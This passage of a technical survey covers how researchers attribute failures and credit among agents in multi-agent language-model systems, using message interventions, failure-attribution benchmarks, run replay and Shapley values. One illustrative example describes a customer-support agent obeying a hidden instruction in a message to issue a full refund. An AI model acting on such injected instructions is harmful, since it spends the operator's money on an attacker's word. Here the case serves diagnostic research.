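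Chance can account for some changes in single runs. When Zhu reran 192 of these cases with identical prompts, the chosen action differed between runs in 14 of them (7.3%). Changing only the label that identified the sender altered the action in 60 of the 959 cases (6.3%), a rate no higher than that of identical reruns, and hardly changed the violation rate. CAPE is also affected by chance, since by definition it counts every changed answer, including those that would have changed on a rerun anyway.

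A stricter test reverses the claim in a message and checks whether the receiver's answer reverses too. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, did this with receivers that had enough evidence to answer on their own. Across five models and five benchmarks, receivers that could answer correctly alone gave a wrong answer in 11.1% of cases after reading another agent's message. The rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and benchmark. In 77 of the 82 switches the researchers examined, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the other agent.

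Changing a correct conclusion in the message to a wrong one lowered accuracy in all 11 combinations tested, and correcting a wrong conclusion raised it in all 11. Changing the conclusion but not the reasoning had a significant effect in four of nine combinations, so the reasoning probably matters as well.

Gong and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. Relabelling the message as unverified tool output made no detectable difference. Receivers still switched when they had answered before reading the message. They rarely switched when called a second time without the message. On one database benchmark, GPT-4o mini lost 17 correct answers with the message and 2 without it. Chance probably still plays some part, because in a larger set of 279 lost answers, 29 came after a correct message.

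As in the audit of latent channels, most of this was not visible in the average. For receivers with their own evidence, messages changed accuracy by −0.6 points overall (interval −4.1 to 3.3), because their helpful and harmful effects nearly cancelled out. A developer who looked only at this average might conclude that the receivers ignored the messages.

These results establish that receivers used the content, but using it can mean simply copying an answer. In a sample of 60 reasoning traces from harmful switches, annotators found that receivers nearly always cited the correct evidence and then adopted the colleague's wrong answer anyway. Sometimes, though, receivers used the reasoning rather than the conclusion. In one set of 22 questions where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in the sender's reasoning 86% of the time. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo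 Chambers* (2026) separates these uses by sending only the facts and reasoning in one condition and only the suggested answer in another. (It also alters activations inside the receiving model, a method that a later section covers.)

### Unnatural replacements

Every test of this kind replaces the message with something else, and an unusual replacement can itself harm performance. Lowe and colleagues warn against setting messages to zero after training, because a neural network may fail on any input unlike those it was trained on, even if the original messages contained nothing useful. They recommend training a separate set of agents without the channel, which few developers could afford to do with large language models.

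Using parts of real messages avoids such inputs, but it gives the receiver wrong information. *LatBridge* (2026), a study of latent messages, replaced the vectors in a message with vectors from a similar task, matched for length and magnitude. With Llama models as receivers, full replacement cut performance from 10.0% to 0.8% in one setting and from 21.8% to 6.5% in another. These drops show that the receivers depended on the message, but not how much the original message helped, because a wrong message can be worse than none.

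Edited messages can also differ from normal ones in unintended ways. Gong and colleagues kept the cited evidence and the step-by-step format when they reversed a conclusion, so some messages may have argued for one answer and ended with another. Shen and colleagues instructed an agent to be wrong, and it may have written differently from an agent that was honestly mistaken. Testing several replacements can help detect such problems. Zhu tried neutral texts with different vocabularies, and each lowered violations by the same 18.8 points, so their specific wording probably didn't cause the drop.

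The most natural replacement is another message that the same sender might have written, as in the C3 method described earlier. But such a replacement can reveal an effect only if the sender's messages vary. If a Planner writes the same good plan every time, resampling the plan changes nothing and the influence measure of Jaques and colleagues is exactly zero, even if the Executor would fail without the plan.

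## Finding the agent and step behind a failure

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which component or message to change. When a team of agents gives a wrong answer, its developer doesn't yet know what to change. The log may run to a hundred steps, several of them may look bad, and the team may have recovered from some of those. Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step responsible for the failure.

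### The decisive error

Most work on this problem uses a definition from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep every earlier step, and call the new run τ^(i,t). Then

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

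A mistake with Δ = 1 is a decisive error, because correcting it turns the failed run into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the failure is attributed to the earliest one.

Unlike in an ordinary intervention, the later steps here may not respond freely to the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Suppose the Executor gets two unrelated figures wrong, at steps 3 and 7, and the answer needs both. If we correct step 3 and let the team continue freely, the Executor may well get the second figure wrong again. In that case neither mistake is decisive, because correcting step 7 alone leaves the first figure wrong. If every agent instead acts correctly after the correction, step 3 is decisive. But then even a harmless mistake at step 1 would be decisive, since everything after it would be correct too.

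For their benchmark, Who&When, Zhang and colleagues had three experts read the logs of 184 failed runs by 127 systems and name the one agent and one step behind each failure. They did not rerun any teams to compute Δ. The systems were answering questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of tasks for general assistants that often require web browsing. The CaptainAgent algorithm assembled the teams that produced 126 of the logs. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an Orchestrator directs specialists such as WebSurfer, a browsing agent.

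The guidelines also required the experts, when several agents made mistakes, to choose the agent with the most serious one, and then that agent's first mistake. The most serious mistake may not be the earliest decisive one. The work took the three experts 84 hours. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, then settled those by discussion.

### Asking a language model to read the log

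Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of automating the job:

- All at once: a model reads the question and the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model sees the log one step at a time and says whether the latest action contains an error. The search stops at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the error, then does the same with that half, until one step is left.

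With GPT-4o, the best accuracy for identifying the agent was 53.5%, achieved by reading everything at once, perhaps because finding which agent misled the team requires comparing them. The best accuracy for the exact step was 14.2%, achieved by going step by step, although a model that stops at the first error can't take into account whether the team later corrected it. Random guessing would have found the step 11.6% of the time. All three figures are averages over the two kinds of team, and over versions with and without the right answer to the question.

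Part of this poor result came from miscounting steps. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *DoVer* that the original all-at-once prompt did not number the steps. GPT-4o named a step beyond the end of the log in 14% of the Magentic-One cases and 21% of the CaptainAgent cases. Numbering the steps more than doubled its accuracy on both.

Later methods add more structure to the analysis. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which breaks the log into subtasks and traces how information passed between them. It discounts errors that the team later corrected. If the team is stuck in a loop, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner when it keeps issuing the same command, and to the executor when it keeps failing even though the planner changes strategy. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao,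 Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which works backwards from the wrong answer and shortlists up to four candidate errors. It then uses a model to assess whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. EMFA doesn't carry out the repairs, so this last stage is still a judgement based on the log.

These are the accuracies for the exact step:

| Method | Magentic-One logs | CaptainAgent logs |
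|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Step by step, without the right answer | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| All at once, numbered steps, with the right answer | 20.7% | 40.5% |
| CHIEF, without the right answer | 29.3% | 45.6% |
| EMFA, without the right answer | 32.8% | 50.0% |

The figures in the CHIEF row come from Liao and colleagues' comparison. CHIEF's developers report 52.0% on the CaptainAgent logs, so the ranking on those logs depends on whose figures one uses. On the Magentic-One logs, EMFA's lead over CHIEF is two logs out of 58. The benchmark is too small to rank methods this close together. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) also points out that the benchmark's decisive errors tend to come early, which favours any method biased towards early steps.

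In *CoLFA* (November 2026), Luo, Ling and Fang ran a larger test. They reran ten earlier methods on newer models, using Who&When and LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. Their method follows handoffs and repeated content back from the final answer, keeps the details of the steps it reaches, and gives the result to a model in one call. In the four main comparisons, it beat the most accurate competitor by 1.8 to 3.3 points while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens. On LongRCA, the 95% intervals for its lead exclude zero. The reduction in tokens suggests that most of a long log is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

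For explaining an agent's role, counting its decisive errors over many runs may matter more than finding the exact step where one run failed. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified WebSurfer as the Magentic-One agent with the most decisive errors, even though they were usually wrong about the step. This is encouraging, but it covers only one team of agents, and errors in individual diagnoses cancel out only if they aren't skewed towards blaming a particular agent.

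Another option is to count the kinds of mistake. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 kinds of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that it is based on more than 1,600 runs. *Dittany* (2026) gives MAST's three broad areas as specification and system design, alignment between agents, and verification and termination of the task. MAST labels a whole run rather than a single step, which suits failures of alignment between agents because an instruction and its execution may both be at fault.

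### What each agent had read

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. In the earlier example of the flight that lands at six in the evening, a developer with such a log couldn't tell whether the Executor overlooked the noon deadline or never received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

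The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and a single coding agent whose planning and tool-using modules count as components. Each run comes with every component's full input, the system's configuration, and an environment for rerunning it. Among methods that only read these records, the best was an agent built on GPT-4o that could look up the input and output of any step. Given the right answer to the task, it identified the component responsible for the failure in 65.9% of runs and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and configuration, it identified the component in about 54% of runs and the step in about 17%.

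Errors early in a run were the hardest to find, at least in Magentic-One. Step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. An early planning mistake may leave no visible sign until much later.

Replaying the run raised step accuracy to 33.3%, which means the method identified the right step in about seven more of the 220 runs. In this version, the diagnosing agent proposes up to three suspects, edits the input at each suspected step, and watches the next three steps for improvement instead of running the task to the end. The developers explain that many failures come from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction may not save the run. That is a sensible reason for stopping early, but it means the replay does not test whether a step was decisive in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

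The labels limit how well any method can score. When three annotators labelled runs independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then discussed the difficult cases until they agreed.

### One failure, two culprits

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. If a later component is supposed to catch a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that component misses it.

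Suppose the Executor invents a date at step 2. It puts the date into its answer at step 3, the Reviewer approves the answer at step 4, and the user gets a wrong date. Correcting step 2 would have prevented the failure. Rejecting the answer at step 4 could also have prevented it, if the Executor had then found the real date. Who&When's formal rule assigns responsibility for the failure to the agent that made the earliest decisive error, which is the Executor. Under TraceElephant's rule, the Reviewer is responsible, because its job was to catch the invented date and the run was recoverable until the Reviewer approved the answer.

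Now suppose the Reviewer's only instruction had been to check the formatting. Every message in the run could be the same, but under TraceElephant's rule the Executor would be responsible. So under that rule, responsibility depends on the agents' specified roles as well as on what happened. This resembles Millikan's view that a part can malfunction only relative to what it is supposed to do. Who&When's rule requires a standard for what counts as a mistake, but not a division of duties.

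*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure from its decisive step. The origin is the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure, and the decisive step is the one whose correction would have avoided it. In this example, the invented date is the origin no matter which component we hold responsible.

TraceElephant's rule is also hard to apply. Agents' choices are partly random, so almost any run could still recover by luck until the final answer goes out. If annotators took "inevitable" literally, they would place the decisive step towards the end of nearly every log. They instead have to judge whether it was reasonable to expect a recovery. They also have to decide how to treat a verifier that was responsible for catching an error but lacked the means to do so, like the TeamBench Verifiers that could not run the code.

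The choice of rule can change the statistics for a whole team. In the first section's example with 1,000 tasks and independent retries, the team failed 232 times:

| What happened | Runs | Who&When's rule | TraceElephant's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, approved | 80 | Executor, first answer | Reviewer |
| Wrong answer, rejected, wrong retry | 128 | Executor, first answer | Executor, retry |
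| Right answer, rejected, wrong retry | 24 | Reviewer | Executor, retry |

The two rules never pick the same step. The Reviewer is responsible for 24 failures under one rule and 80 under the other, and the two groups have no runs in common. A Reviewer that never made a mistake would prevent 72 failures. It would prevent all 24 in the last row and 48 of the 80 in the first, because a retry succeeds 60% of the time. So neither rule's count measures how much a better Reviewer would help.

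An accuracy of 30% or 50% on one benchmark measures how well a method reproduces that benchmark's rule as its annotators applied it. A method could do badly on Who&When and still give a developer useful advice.

### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the run

Ma and colleagues looked again at 29 of the Magentic-One logs in Who&When and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the team had tried several strategies in turn, each with its own mistakes. In one log, the team first scrolled through a web page and then tried a calendar. The Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click a control that did not exist, and WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Five of the 14 logs had this kind of shared fault between two agents. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some logs had more than one of these problems.)

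DoVer, their alternative, treats a diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. It splits a failed run into trials, each made up of one plan and the steps that carry it out. A language model proposes a faulty step for each trial and writes a correction, which can be a new plan or a new instruction from the Orchestrator to another agent. The software restores the state just before that step, inserts the correction and runs the team from there three times. The published logs didn't contain enough information to restart a run, so Ma and colleagues first had to produce new failures.

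The reruns succeeded on 17.6% of the Who&When tasks, 27.5% of other, easier GAIA tasks, and 49.0% of tasks from GSMPlus, a set of school mathematics problems that a different team attempted. Two methods that criticise a run only after it has ended fixed none of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When.

Some of DoVer's reruns might have succeeded without any correction. The two comparison methods don't measure this, because neither restarts the run at the suspected step with nothing changed. The success rates of Ma and colleagues' initial runs give a rough idea of how often it might happen. Only 5 of the 57 Who&When tasks succeeded (9%), compared with 42% of the easier GAIA tasks and 91% of the mathematics problems. The share of successful repairs rises in the same order. Failures on easier tasks may be easier to repair, but lucky reruns would produce the same pattern. The 49% repair rate on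 the mathematics problems is the hardest to interpret, since a team that solves nine problems in ten may well solve a failed one on a second attempt.

DoVer's criteria for judging hypotheses are stricter than those for its repair rate. A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if at least two carry out the correction but make little or no progress. Ma and colleagues validated or refuted about 30% to 60% of their hypotheses, depending on the tasks. Most of the rest were inconclusive, often because an agent did not follow the new instruction.

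*CausalFlow*, which works on single agents, uses a looser test. It tries three replacements for a step and calls the step causally responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. If an unedited rerun would succeed 20% of the time, three replacements that have no effect would still produce at least one success in 49% of cases, but they would meet DoVer's two-out-of-three rule in only 10%. CausalFlow repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs, but 354 of its 555 repairs come from benchmarks where a model predicted the outcome instead of running the remaining steps.

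Even a repair that works every time may not reveal what went wrong, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. A new instruction that tells WebSurfer exactly where to look might rescue a run even if the original instruction was adequate. An edit that supplies the right answer just before the end would rescue any run. CausalFlow partly guards against this by choosing the smallest edit that works. A stronger check would be to give the same extra help at a step that nobody suspects and see whether that also rescues the run.

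A failed repair doesn't rule out the suspected step as the cause, since a better correction might have worked. In one case, WebSurfer couldn't follow an instruction to jump to the bottom of a page because it had no tool for that. Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, and DoVer could then repair three runs that had been inconclusive. No single step explains those failures well, because WebSurfer lacked an ability that its role required and would have lacked it in every run.

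### Whether there is one culprit

A run can have no decisive error, one, or several. The run with two wrong figures, at steps 3 and 7, has none if the team responds freely after each correction. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to such runs by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. The run with the invented date has two decisive errors, and choosing the earlier one is only a convention.

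Experts often disagree about which steps are responsible for a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered responsible in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the team of agents to search the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. The paper keeps all the experts' answers and reasons, and ranks steps by how many experts chose them.

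They also argue that language models seemed bad at this task because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation. In Ma and colleagues' review, GPT-5 matched 7% of the uncertain labels and 53% of the labels that the reviewers did not dispute. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 still missed nearly half of the undisputed labels, though 29 logs is a small sample.

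How much annotators disagree also depends on the task. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), their agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120.

Planting errors avoids some of this reliance on opinion. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, its developers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* uses a weaker version, in which an agent is told to make a mistake and that step counts as decisive if the run fails, even though the run might have failed anyway. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. They also don't guarantee a single culprit, because a verifier that should have caught the planted error may have missed it. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some Who&When Pro runs have several acceptable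 answers.

A developer can measure how much each correction helps instead of blaming a single agent or step. Take a run from the 1,000-task example in which the Reviewer approved a wrong answer. Correcting the first answer and rerunning the rest succeeds 96% of the time, and correcting the verdict succeeds 60% of the time. Both corrections would probably pass DoVer's test. But with no correction, rerunning from the first answer succeeds 76.8% of the time and rerunning from the verdict succeeds 48%, because the Reviewer usually catches the error on a second look. The corrections therefore add 19.2 and 12 percentage points. These gains can't be added up to divide the blame, since each correction makes the other less necessary.

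## Dividing responsibility among components that interact

When a Reviewer approves an Executor's wrong answer, correcting either step could make the run succeed, so both share responsibility for the failure in some proportion. One way to find the proportions is to rerun the system from a chosen step, as Shah's tool Causal Agent Replay (June 2026) does. It keeps everything in the failed run before that step, then has the same model generate the step again and continue to the end. It repeats this many times and measures how much less often the run fails.

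In Shah's main example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call issues the refund, but the agent has already decided by then. Resampling the call therefore changes little, while resampling the decision often prevents the refund.

### Redrawing a step redraws the later ones

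Redrawing the order lookup can also prevent the refund, even though nothing was wrong with the lookup, because the agent then makes all its later choices again and may decide against the refund. The cause therefore can't be located from the size of an effect. Mahale's four-step chain had the same problem.

Shah addresses this with a "point-of-commitment" rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. That step, which is the decision in the refund example, is the last point at which a new choice detectably rescues the run.

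The rule selects only one step even when several matter. In the 1,000-task example, suppose the Reviewer approved a wrong answer. Redrawing the answer rescues 76.8% of runs and redrawing the verdict rescues 48%, but the rule selects the verdict because it came later. The choice can also depend on the number of repetitions. A late step that rescues 2% of runs might be indistinguishable from zero after 50 repetitions but detectable after 5,000, and the point of commitment would then move.

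Another solution is to resample the later steps on both sides of the comparison. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in a benchmark where a model tries to repair another agent's failed run by replacing one action. The model's score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate when the software repeats the original action and the agent continues afresh. Rescues due to later luck appear in both rates and cancel out, whereas DoVer's repair rates did not control for them. On 62 failed runs of simulated office tasks, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Making one strong model intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so the end of a run is often a poor place to repair it. Canale and Soulis also note that a repair can be effective at a step other than the one where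 the run first went wrong.

We can apply the same comparison to the approved wrong answer. If we redraw everything, the team fails 23.2% of the time. If we keep the wrong answer and redraw the verdict, it fails 52% of the time, and if we keep both, it always fails. The answer therefore adds 28.8 percentage points to the failure rate and the verdict adds another 48, which accounts for the full increase of 76.8.

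However, this split depends on which component we keep first. If we start by keeping the approval and redrawing the answer, the team fails 40% of the time. The verdict then adds only 16.8 points, and the answer adds 60.

### Averaging over the orders

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over all the orders. Call the components or steps "players", and let v(S) be the value when only the group S is present, or in this case, the failure rate when we keep only the steps in S as they were. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

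φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't contain i, including the empty group. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds to S. In the example, the answer gets 44.4 points, the average of 28.8 and 60, and the verdict gets 32.4, the average of 48 and 16.8.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these four conditions:

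- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the total effect.
- Symmetry: players that add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- Null player: a player that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two scores, each player's value is the sum of its values for the two.

The symmetry and efficiency properties of the Shapley value solve the problem of dividing credit among the three duplicate agents from the section on ablation, whose identical answers were together worth 14 points. Each agent's Shapley value is a third of that, or about 4.7 points.

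Shah tested the tool on an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. A redrawn step goes wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other. The failure probabilities are:

| Bad steps kept | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Either one | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Redrawing both steps lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, so the total effect is 0.91. If we redraw one step and keep the other bad, the probability drops from 1 to 0.3. Each step then has an effect of 0.7, and the two effects sum to 1.4, which is more than the total. If we instead measure each step's effect with the other step redrawn, keeping the step bad raises the probability only from 0.09 to 0.3. Each effect is then 0.21, and their sum is less than half the total. The Shapley value averages 0.7 and 0.21, so each step gets 0.455 and the two add up to 0.91.

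Redrawing one step and running forward changes the effects again, to 0.91 for the first step and 0.7 for the second, because redrawing the first step also redraws the second. The point-of-commitment rule would select the second step, although the two contribute equally.

Shah's tool estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. The sum was 0.909. The tool estimates the values because an exact calculation needs every possible group of steps, and 20 steps form more than a million groups. It samples random orders and pairs each with its reverse. The nearly equal split is better evidence that this works than the accurate sum, because the contributions along any one order add up to the total by construction.

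Real runs are harder because the software must correctly restore the state before each step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that Shah validated the tool only on two synthetic models and gave no figure for how faithfully it replays a run. They tested restoration on a benchmark whose tools fail at random, with a scripted agent in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not record how far the program had got in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference.

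None of these differences changed the final grade, and Shah's estimates need only the right probabilities, not an exact replay. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Shah's estimates are wrong, but it does give a reason to test restored states against the original run, since comparing copies with one another can't replace that test.

### What it means to leave a component out

The four conditions fix the division only once we choose how to measure v(S), including what happens to the players outside S. Shah redraws those players' steps from the same model, which measures responsibility relative to what that model usually does. Suppose the first of the two steps goes wrong every time the tool redraws it, and the second still goes wrong 30% of the time. The Shapley values are then 0 and 0.7. The first step gets no responsibility because redrawing it never helps, although it may be the first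 thing a developer should replace.

When the players are whole agents, a researcher can remove the absent ones, replace them or silence them. The choice can reverse a ranking, as the Executor and the Reviewer from the 1,000-task example show. If we remove agents, a team without an Executor scores zero, the Executor alone scores 60%, and both together score 76.8%. We could instead replace the Executor's model with one that is right 50% of the time and the Reviewer with one that accepts everything. The four possible teams then score 50%, 60%, 67.5% and 76.8%. These are the Shapley values in percentage points:

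| Absent agents are | Executor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 68.4 | 8.4 |
| Replaced | 9.65 | 17.15 |

Both rows are correct. The first is relevant to whether the team needs an Executor at all, and the second to whether the better Executor model is worth its price.

Lu and colleagues found the same dependence in real teams when they compared deleting agents with swapping their models, as described earlier. They also tried a third change, automatically improving an agent's prompt. When they improved only one agent's prompt, choosing the agent by its Shapley value for prompt improvement gave an average success rate of 49.1%, compared with 44.2% when they chose it by its Shapley value for removal. An agent that the team can't do without may already have a good prompt.

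Trying every group of agents is often unnecessary. Changing one agent at a time, while leaving the others unchanged, used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens, and its rankings correlated with the Shapley rankings at 0.66 to 0.82. It picked agents for prompt improvement almost as well, with 48.0% success. But the correlations fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 on WorkBench, where two agents had the same role.

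An agent may also have several jobs, and measuring the effect of removing it from only one understates its contribution. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system in which models of different sizes are candidates for each task, sit on a jury and contribute to a shared memory. The paper calculates a model's Shapley value by removing it from all three roles. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, had a relatively high value on coding tasks even though the system rarely chose it to do them, because its judgements and memories helped the other models.

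Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a way to remove agents partway through a run. The software replays the original run up to the first turn of a removed agent. After that, removed agents either do nothing or are replaced by a fixed reference model, and the remaining agents write new messages with fixed random seeds. An agent can get a negative value if the team does better without it.

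Their proposal uses Shapley values only for successful runs. In a failed run with a score of zero, the agents' credits would have to sum to zero, which leaves no reward to share. For failures, they instead look for the first error and take care not to penalise later agents that tried to repair it. They haven't tested the framework in experiments.

### Dividing credit from a single run

Three agents can form seven non-empty groups, so exact Shapley values require seven runs per task. Jiang and colleagues try to get the values from one run by tracing the content of the messages, an approach they call semantic cooperative games.

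The method starts from a scoring rubric, which lists the points the final output should contain and a weight for each. A language model traces every point back through the messages to find which agents introduced, reworded or combined the information behind it. This produces groups of agents that would each be enough to support the point. If one group contains another, the method drops the larger one. It then calculates Shapley values from the remaining groups.

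Suppose one agent supplies a key piece of evidence, a second rewords it, and a third writes the final point directly from the original evidence. The first and third agents are enough to produce the point, so each gets half the credit and the second gets none.

Jiang and colleagues first tested this on 50 medical questions from the HealthBench benchmark. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question, and the software combined their outputs. The method's ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.814 with the exact Shapley ranking, where 1 means identical. Removing one agent at a time scored 0.575, and asking a language model to judge the contributions directly scored 0.479. The method needed about 14 model calls per question, 85.7% fewer than the 96 needed for the exact values.

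The reduction is what one would expect from one run instead of seven, and it grows with the number of agents. But the agents in this test did not interact, a design Jiang and colleagues chose because they can prove that the two kinds of Shapley value are equal in that case. This makes the test an easy one.

Their second test used four workflows in which agents had different roles, such as summarising meetings and applying legal rules, with 50 cases each. No exact values were available, so they planted errors in each agent's output and measured how far the score dropped. The credit from the undisturbed run had an average correlation with this drop of 0.87 for medium and strong errors and 0.61 for weak ones.

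The exceptions matter to anyone using credit to decide which agents to protect. Some agents contributed little content but controlled enough of the workflow that corrupting them ruined the result. A router that only decides which specialist gets a question could be such an agent. Tracing content also can't show what the other agents would have written without a particular agent. If the Planner mentions a fact first and the Executor copies it, the Planner gets credit even if the Executor would have found the fact on its own.

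### Using credit to train agents

Developers can also use credit to train a team. If every agent receives the same reward for a correct final answer, training reinforces even useless or harmful actions whenever the rest of the team succeeds. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a training method for a planner that hands subtasks to workers with tools such as web search. One model fills all the roles, with a different prompt for each.

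Each agent's reward combines three parts. Every agent gets 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An agent also earns a reward for valid tool calls, and it receives individual credit. For worker m in run τ, the credit is

credit_m = R(τ) − R(τ without m)

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the software masks the worker's part to produce the second run. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

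The formula leaves out one worker at a time and doesn't average over groups, so it lacks the efficiency property of Shapley values, even though the paper calls the credit Shapley-based. If a correct answer needs two workers, each gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2. If two workers duplicate each other, both get zero. The planner's credit also can't be negative, so this part of the reward never penalises a bad plan directly.

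SHARP still improved the results. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it averaged 32.56 over four benchmarks of research questions, compared with 30.81 for the best earlier multi-agent method and 27.89 for a single agent trained by reinforcement learning. Most of its lead came from MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. SHARP scored 50.76 there, compared with 47.00 for the earlier method. On another benchmark, FRAMES, their scores were almost the same, at 37.29 and 37.10.

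An ablation on MuSiQue gives an example of interacting parts. The score was 47.00 without individual credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner alone, 48.00 with credit for the workers alone, and 50.76 with both. The joint gain of 3.76 is more than the sum of the separate gains, 0.6 and 1.0. Shapley values would assign 1.68 points of the joint gain to the planner's credit and 2.08 to the workers'.

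After training with SHARP, 4.40% of worker calls had negative credit, compared with 5.48% in the baseline, and 12.96% had positive credit, compared with 11.03%. Training rewarded this credit, so some improvement was likely. More than four fifths of the calls still had no measured effect on the outcome. Some were probably useless, but others may have duplicated useful work.

### Following one action through the other agents

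Shapley values can also divide the effect of a single action. If one agent had acted differently at one moment, part of the change in the outcome would have come from the other agents' responses. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues separate that part from the rest in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024).

Their main example is a simulation of treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends a treatment, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. In one failed run, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead chosen vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82.

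Vasopressors would have affected the patient's body, but they would also have led the clinician and the AI to make different decisions later. To separate these effects, let Y(x, z) be the probability of success if the patient gets treatment x at step 10 and all later decisions are the ones that would have followed treatment z. "Old" stands for ventilation and "new" for vasopressors. The original run failed, so Y(old, old) is 0. There are then three effects:

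- The total counterfactual effect is Y(new, new) − Y(old, old), or 0.82. It is the difference that the other treatment would have made in this run.
- The total agent-specific effect is Y(old, new) − Y(old, old), or 0.374. The patient still gets ventilation, but the clinician and the AI later act as they would have acted after vasopressors.
- The reverse state-specific effect is Y(old, new) − Y(new, new), or −0.446. It is the loss if the later decisions stay changed but the patient never gets the vasopressors.

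The total effect equals the agent-specific effect minus the reverse state-specific effect, so 0.82 = 0.374 − (−0.446). About 46% of the benefit would have come through later decisions and 54% through the patient's state.

The reverse effect differs from the effect of changing the treatment while keeping all later decisions as they were, which is Y(new, old) − Y(old, old). Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this second quantity and the agent-specific effect don't generally add up to the total. For example, vasopressors may help more when later treatment suits them. The formula changes the decisions first and the treatment second, so any such joint benefit falls within the 0.446. Changing the treatment first would count it as part of the agents' effect. The 54% is therefore not the share that vasopressors would have achieved with later decisions unchanged.

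They then divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI, using a definition from an earlier paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024). To find the effect that passes through the clinician alone, one imagines three versions of the run. The first has the new treatment, and the second is the run as it happened. The third has the old treatment, with the clinician's later actions copied from the first version and the AI's from the second. The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the second.

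The third version is necessary because simpler methods, which block some of the causal paths, can give strange results. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's recommendations and take over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A different early recommendation may change the patient's state, and so whether the clinician takes over later. A method that blocks the direct effect of the AI's action on the patient's state would miss this and always give an effect of zero. If that path is unblocked, the method can find an effect through a clinician even when the clinician never overrides the AI.

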